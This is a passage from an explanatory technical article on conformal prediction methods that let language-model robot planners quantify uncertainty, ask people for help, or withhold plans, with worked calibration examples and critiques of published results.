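Labelling becomes easier, though, because the engineer describes the goal state of each calibration task once and the simulator marks every sampled action as right or wrong. Unlike KnowNo's labels, the goals still apply when the provider changes the planner.

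### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) developed conformal language modelling for open-ended answers. The method samples answers from the model one at a time and collects them in a set. A rejection rule drops low-quality answers and those that nearly repeat one already in the set. A stopping rule ends the sampling once the set as a whole looks good enough. Calibration chooses the cut-offs for these rules so that the final set contains at least one acceptable answer at the target rate.

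To choose the cut-offs, the engineer needs a test of whether each sampled answer is acceptable. For a trivia question, the sample can be compared with a reference answer. For a robot, a person or a simulator would have to check the samples, and 400 tasks with 20 samples each give up to 8,000 answers to check. Grouping the answers reduces that number, but any grouping errors then carry over into the labels.

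The method suits a robot in that it can stop early on a clear request and keep sampling on a vague one. However, Noorani and colleagues point out that such methods can only reach coverage levels that the model's samples support. The user also can't set the number of queries directly, because the chosen coverage level determines it.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen answer

Noorani and colleagues remove this ceiling with the "everything else" label, which enters a prediction set when the right answer may be one that the model has not yet produced. The Good–Turing formula scores the label by estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen answers and therefore the chance that the next answer is new. The estimate is the share of samples whose answer appeared exactly once. If one of 20 samples is hidden, its answer is new compared with the other 19 only if it appeared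 exactly once among the 20, so this share is the fraction of samples that would be new if hidden.

A similar argument leads to the stopping rule. One more query lowers the missing mass, on average, by the chance that two new answers would match each other but no earlier answer. Among t samples there are t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and N₂ of them consist of an answer that appeared exactly twice. This chance is therefore estimated as 2N₂/(t(t − 1)), which is close to the 2N₂/t² that Noorani and colleagues use.

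The rule sends queries to tasks whose answers vary moderately. If ten queries all gave the same answer, or all gave different answers, N₂ is 0 and so is the estimated gain from another query. When all the answers differ, the estimated missing mass is 1, but there seem to be so many possible answers that one more query would hardly reduce it. The rule would also stop after the first query, when no answer can have appeared twice, so a robot needs a minimum number of queries before applying it.

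Good–Turing also estimates the probabilities of seen answers, but these estimates can be unreliable with few samples. An answer that appeared r times in t samples gets (r + 1)/t × Nᵣ₊₁/Nᵣ, where Nᵣ is the number of answers that appeared r times. An answer that appeared 10 times therefore gets an estimate of 0 if no answer appeared 11 times. Noorani and colleagues instead scaled the ordinary frequencies down in their experiments to make room for the missing mass. With counts of 10, 7, 1, 1 and 1, the first two answers get .425 and about .30 instead of .50 and .35.

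Suppose a robot's planner is calibrated on 400 tasks with ε = 0.1, and on 45 of them it never produced the right action. The threshold is the 361st-smallest nonconformity score. The 355 tasks with a sampled right action have scores of at most 1, so the threshold is the sixth-smallest score among the other 45.

- Every sampled action enters every set, so the robot acts alone only when all the samples agree.
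- The "everything else" label enters only when the estimated missing mass is at least the sixth-highest of those 45. If that value is .40, the robot asks an open question only when at least 8 of its 20 samples are answers that appeared once.

With the label, the sets cover 361 of the 400 tasks, compared with at most 355 without it, and the robot can still act alone on a clear request.

The worst of the remaining 39 tasks are those where the planner repeats one wrong action 20 times. The missing mass is then estimated at 0, and the robot carries out the wrong action. Good–Turing estimates the probability that the planner's next answer will be new, not whether its answers are correct. Noorani and colleagues' proof that their rules are optimal assumes that the model's answers follow the same distribution as the correct ones. Their coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, but the usefulness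 of the sets depends on it.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, conformal language modelling and its later variant SCOPE-Gen. On a task of naming shapes from their drawing commands, with Llama 3 8B and a target of 60%, the label appeared in 7% of the new method's sets, against 40% for conformal language modelling and 38% for SCOPE-Gen. Part of the improvement came from choosing the number of queries separately for each task, and the new score reduced the label's frequency further.

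These tests count any set with the "everything else" label as covering the right answer, because the label includes whatever the model missed. On questions about dates, the new method reached 71% coverage, but 25% of its sets contained the label, so only 46% covered the right answer without it. For a robot, the 25% with the label would be tasks on which the person has to state the action.

The estimates also depend on grouping equivalent answers correctly, which Noorani and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B. If a planner words the same action in 20 ways and the classifier treats them all as different, every answer appears once and the estimated missing mass is 1. The robot would then ask an open question even though the planner chose the same action every time.

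### Building a formula one piece at a time

A planner can also write its plan in a formal language, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, translate instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the formula is

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd)).

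The diamond means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The robot must at some point pick up the red box, and after that be in storage and put the box down. A separate planning program then computes movements that satisfy the formula, so a mistake in the translation makes the robot behave incorrectly.

The method splits one open-ended answer into a series of short ones. At each step, the prompt contains the rules of the notation, some worked examples, the instruction and the formula so far, and the model generates only the next piece.

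1. The program queries the main model ten times and discards any reply that breaks the rules.
2. It merges replies that name the same thing in different words, and scores each piece by its share of the valid replies.
3. It keeps the pieces that reach the threshold. If only one remains, that piece joins the formula.
4. If several remain, a second model answers the same question, and the program keeps the pieces that are in both models' sets.
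5. If several still remain, a person chooses. If none remains, or the right piece is missing, the translation fails.

The process repeats until the model returns a symbol that ends the formula.

In the paper's example, the five replies at the third step are "p_red_box" twice, "p_red_package", "p_green_bottle" and one invalid string. The four valid replies give the red box a score of .50 and the other two actions .25 each. The word vectors for the box and the package have a similarity of .80, above the cut-off of .75, so the program merges the two actions and raises the red box's score to .75. The program never merges names with different numbers, such as "box_1" and "package_2". The same rule could help a household robot keep apart two bowls that its camera has labelled separately.

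Dividing by the number of valid replies can make a score misleadingly high. If nine of ten replies are invalid, the valid reply gets a score of 1, even though the model handled the question poorly.

Calibration extends KnowNo's lowest-score rule to two models. Each calibration task gets the lowest frequency that either model gave to the correct piece at any step. With 200 calibration tasks, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score for a 95% target and the second-lowest for a 99% target. At 99%, the threshold therefore falls to zero if, in two or more tasks, at least one model never produced the correct piece for some step. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that the prediction set would then have to contain every possible output. Their program builds its sets only from sampled pieces, so the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

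The experiments used GPT-4o (2024) as the main model and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) as the second. The 1,000 instructions were delivery and transport tasks such as "Pick up bottle 3 from kitchen 2 but never enter living room 1". Each of the ten runs used 200 tasks for calibration and 20 for testing.

| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Steps with a question to the person | Tasks with at least one question |
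|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | yes | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | no | 95.3% | 3.4% | 30% |
| 97% | yes | 96.8% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 97% | no | 97.0% | 4.0% | 36% |
| 99% | yes | 99.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 99% | no | 98.2% | 7.4% | 36.5% |

The second model took over almost all of the person's work without a clear loss of accuracy. Always taking the main model's most frequent piece, with no threshold and no help, gave 87.4% correct formulas on a separate sample of 182 tasks. With no second model and a 95% target, cutting the replies per step from ten to five raised the share of tasks with a question from 30% to 58%.

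Differences of one or two percentage points in success rate mean little with about 200 test tasks per setting. Ten runs of 20 tasks would give rates in multiples of half a point, but several of the rates are not, so the actual number of tests is uncertain.

The questions that remain are hard for an ordinary user to answer, because the person has to choose the next piece of a logical formula. Most of the models' errors were misplaced parentheses. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the main model wrote

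◇(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ □monument_3,

where the square means "always". This requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The correct formula has the last part inside the parentheses, so that the robot only has to stay once it has arrived. Someone who can't write temporal logic, which is the reason for having a translator, may not see the difference.

The guarantee is also relative to the labels. One of the paper's sample tasks is "Never pick up crate 8", with the formula □¬crate_8. Under the paper's naming rules, that formula forbids going near the crate, and picking it up is written "p_crate_8". This may be a misprint, but with such labels in the calibration set, the guarantee would be for the wrong formulas.

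Accuracy dropped much more on unfamiliar tasks. Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the thresholds from the delivery tasks and tested the method on sending messages, interacting with people and exploring. With a 95% target, 79.5% of the formulas were correct, and the method asked the person a question on only 3.5% of tasks. When it failed, the models had either agreed on wrong pieces or never produced the right ones, and neither leads to a question that could repair the formula.

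Sundarsingh and colleagues connected the translator to a planning program and demonstrated it on ground robots that navigated and moved objects. They report success rates for the translations but not for the robot runs.

### Accepting or withholding a whole formula

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, argue that a set of candidate formulas is of little use to a planning program, which can execute only one. Their method leaves the translator unchanged and decides whether to pass on its formula or withhold it, using two signals that require only text.

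The first is back-translation, in which GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original instruction on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. One instruction required a condition to hold "for the first 3 to 12 time units" after a trigger, but the translator attached the time window to the trigger. GPT-5.4 scored the back-translation 95, 70, 40 and 68 out of 100, an average of about 68. The suspicion score was therefore 1 − .68 = .32, and the method withheld the formula.

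The second signal is agreement among five repeated translations. Grouping translations by meaning is much more reliable in a formal language, because a program can put formulas in a standard form and test whether they are equivalent, so reordering the two sides of an "and" makes no difference. The suspicion score is one minus the share of translations in the largest group, and the final score is the average of the two signals.

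The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing the correct answer. The loss here is 1 if the method accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. The engineer sorts n calibration formulas from least to most suspicious and sets the cut-off as high as possible while

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ risk budget.

With 200 calibration formulas and a budget of 10%, the method can accept at most 19 wrong formulas. If the least suspicious group of tied formulas contains more than 19 wrong ones, no cut-off works, so the method withholds everything.

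The tests used three languages. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits to temporal logic, and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations such as one object being inside another. GPT-5.2, with 20 worked examples, translated into STL and linear temporal logic, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B translated into SpaTiaL. With STL and a 10% budget, the shares of all instructions that led to an accepted wrong formula were:

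| Basic statements in the formula | Accept everything | Threshold calibrated for coverage | Threshold calibrated for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 42.3% | 32.6% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 32.9% | 9.7% |
| 4 or more | 55.1% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The middle method uses the same scores with the ordinary conformal quantile. It performs badly because coverage ensures that correct formulas pass the threshold but does not limit how many wrong ones also pass. For STL, it exceeded the budget in 13 of the 18 combinations of difficulty and budget. The risk-calibrated threshold met the budget or came within one standard error of it in all 18, though in one case only by withholding everything.

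This safety requires many refusals. When Wang and colleagues calibrated one threshold for all STL difficulties at a 10% risk budget, the method accepted 34.7% of the formulas. A perfect score would have accepted about 63%, and a random one about 21%. The 10% is a share of all instructions, including those whose formulas were withheld. If the method uses its whole budget, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas are wrong, or about 29%. That is better than the translator's 47% error rate, but "10% risk" does not mean that 90% of accepted plans are right.

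With the better SpaTiaL translator, the method accepted 88.9% of the formulas at the same budget, so at most about 11% of the accepted formulas were wrong. For linear temporal logic, where more than half of the translations were wrong, it accepted no formulas.

The two signals catch different errors. On STL, agreement alone detected wrong formulas with an AUROC of .655, back-translation alone with .634, and the average of the two with .706. When all five samples agreed on an STL translation, it was still wrong 37.5% of the time. These translations all tied at the lowest suspicion score, so agreement alone could not meet any budget below 27%. Back-translation breaks the ties but can't resolve ambiguous wording, and the benchmark contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas.

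Wang and colleagues add a filter for unfamiliar instructions, which ConformalNL2LTL lacks. The filter represents each instruction as a vector, measures its distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set, and rejects it if it is farther away than about 95% of familiar ones. They tested the filter on STL by calibrating at one difficulty and translating at another, with a 10% risk budget. In their results table, the filter lowered the risk to between 2.6% and 7.6% in five of the six combinations, but the sixth stayed at 15.1%. It rejected 39.5% of the simplest instructions with one calibration set and 32.1% with another. The remaining risk was 2.6% both times because the extra rejections were of correct translations.

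Even without any shift, the risk in this experiment was 12.5% and 13.7% at two of the three difficulties. The guarantee averages over calibration sets, so the risk after a single calibration can exceed the target. The preprint's text and table also give different counts of the shifts that raised the risk, which is a reason not to rely on the finer differences.

These tests compare formulas with reference formulas and don't involve a moving robot. A robot using the method would tell the person it had no reliable plan. Unlike KnowNo, it would have no options to show, so the person would have to rephrase the instruction or write the formula.

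### What lettered options still do better

A query with lettered options gives a probability for every option in one call, and the model sees all the options when it answers. Free-form methods mostly have to estimate their scores by querying the model repeatedly. The red-box formula has 12 pieces, counting parentheses and the end symbol, so ConformalNL2LTL needs at least 120 queries for it. SCP-NL2TL needs about eight (the translation, five repeats, the back-translation and the judgement), and KnowNo needs two.

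When the threshold falls to zero, a fixed list keeps its coverage, but sampled candidates need an extra label such as "everything else" to maintain coverage.

Of these experiments, KnowNo's robot trials come closest to free-form action on real hardware, since the planner wrote its own options in plain English. But the tabletop arm could only pick things up and put them down, and the kitchen robot mostly relied on a trained controller for similar tasks. An option that required other skills would fail even if it described exactly what the person wanted.

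An engineer with access to log-probabilities could combine the approaches. The planner writes 20 free-form actions, a simulator groups them by effect, and the program makes a lettered list of one action from each of the largest groups plus "an option not listed here". The second query then scores the list as in KnowNo. The scoring still takes little compute, the question stays readable, and the list reflects what the planner tends to write. Grouping errors could still put the same action on the list twice, and the score for "an option not listed here" would still depend on how well the model judges what it has left out. The Good–Turing estimate from the same 20 samples is a check on that score, because a high missing mass with a low score suggests that the list is less complete than the score implies.
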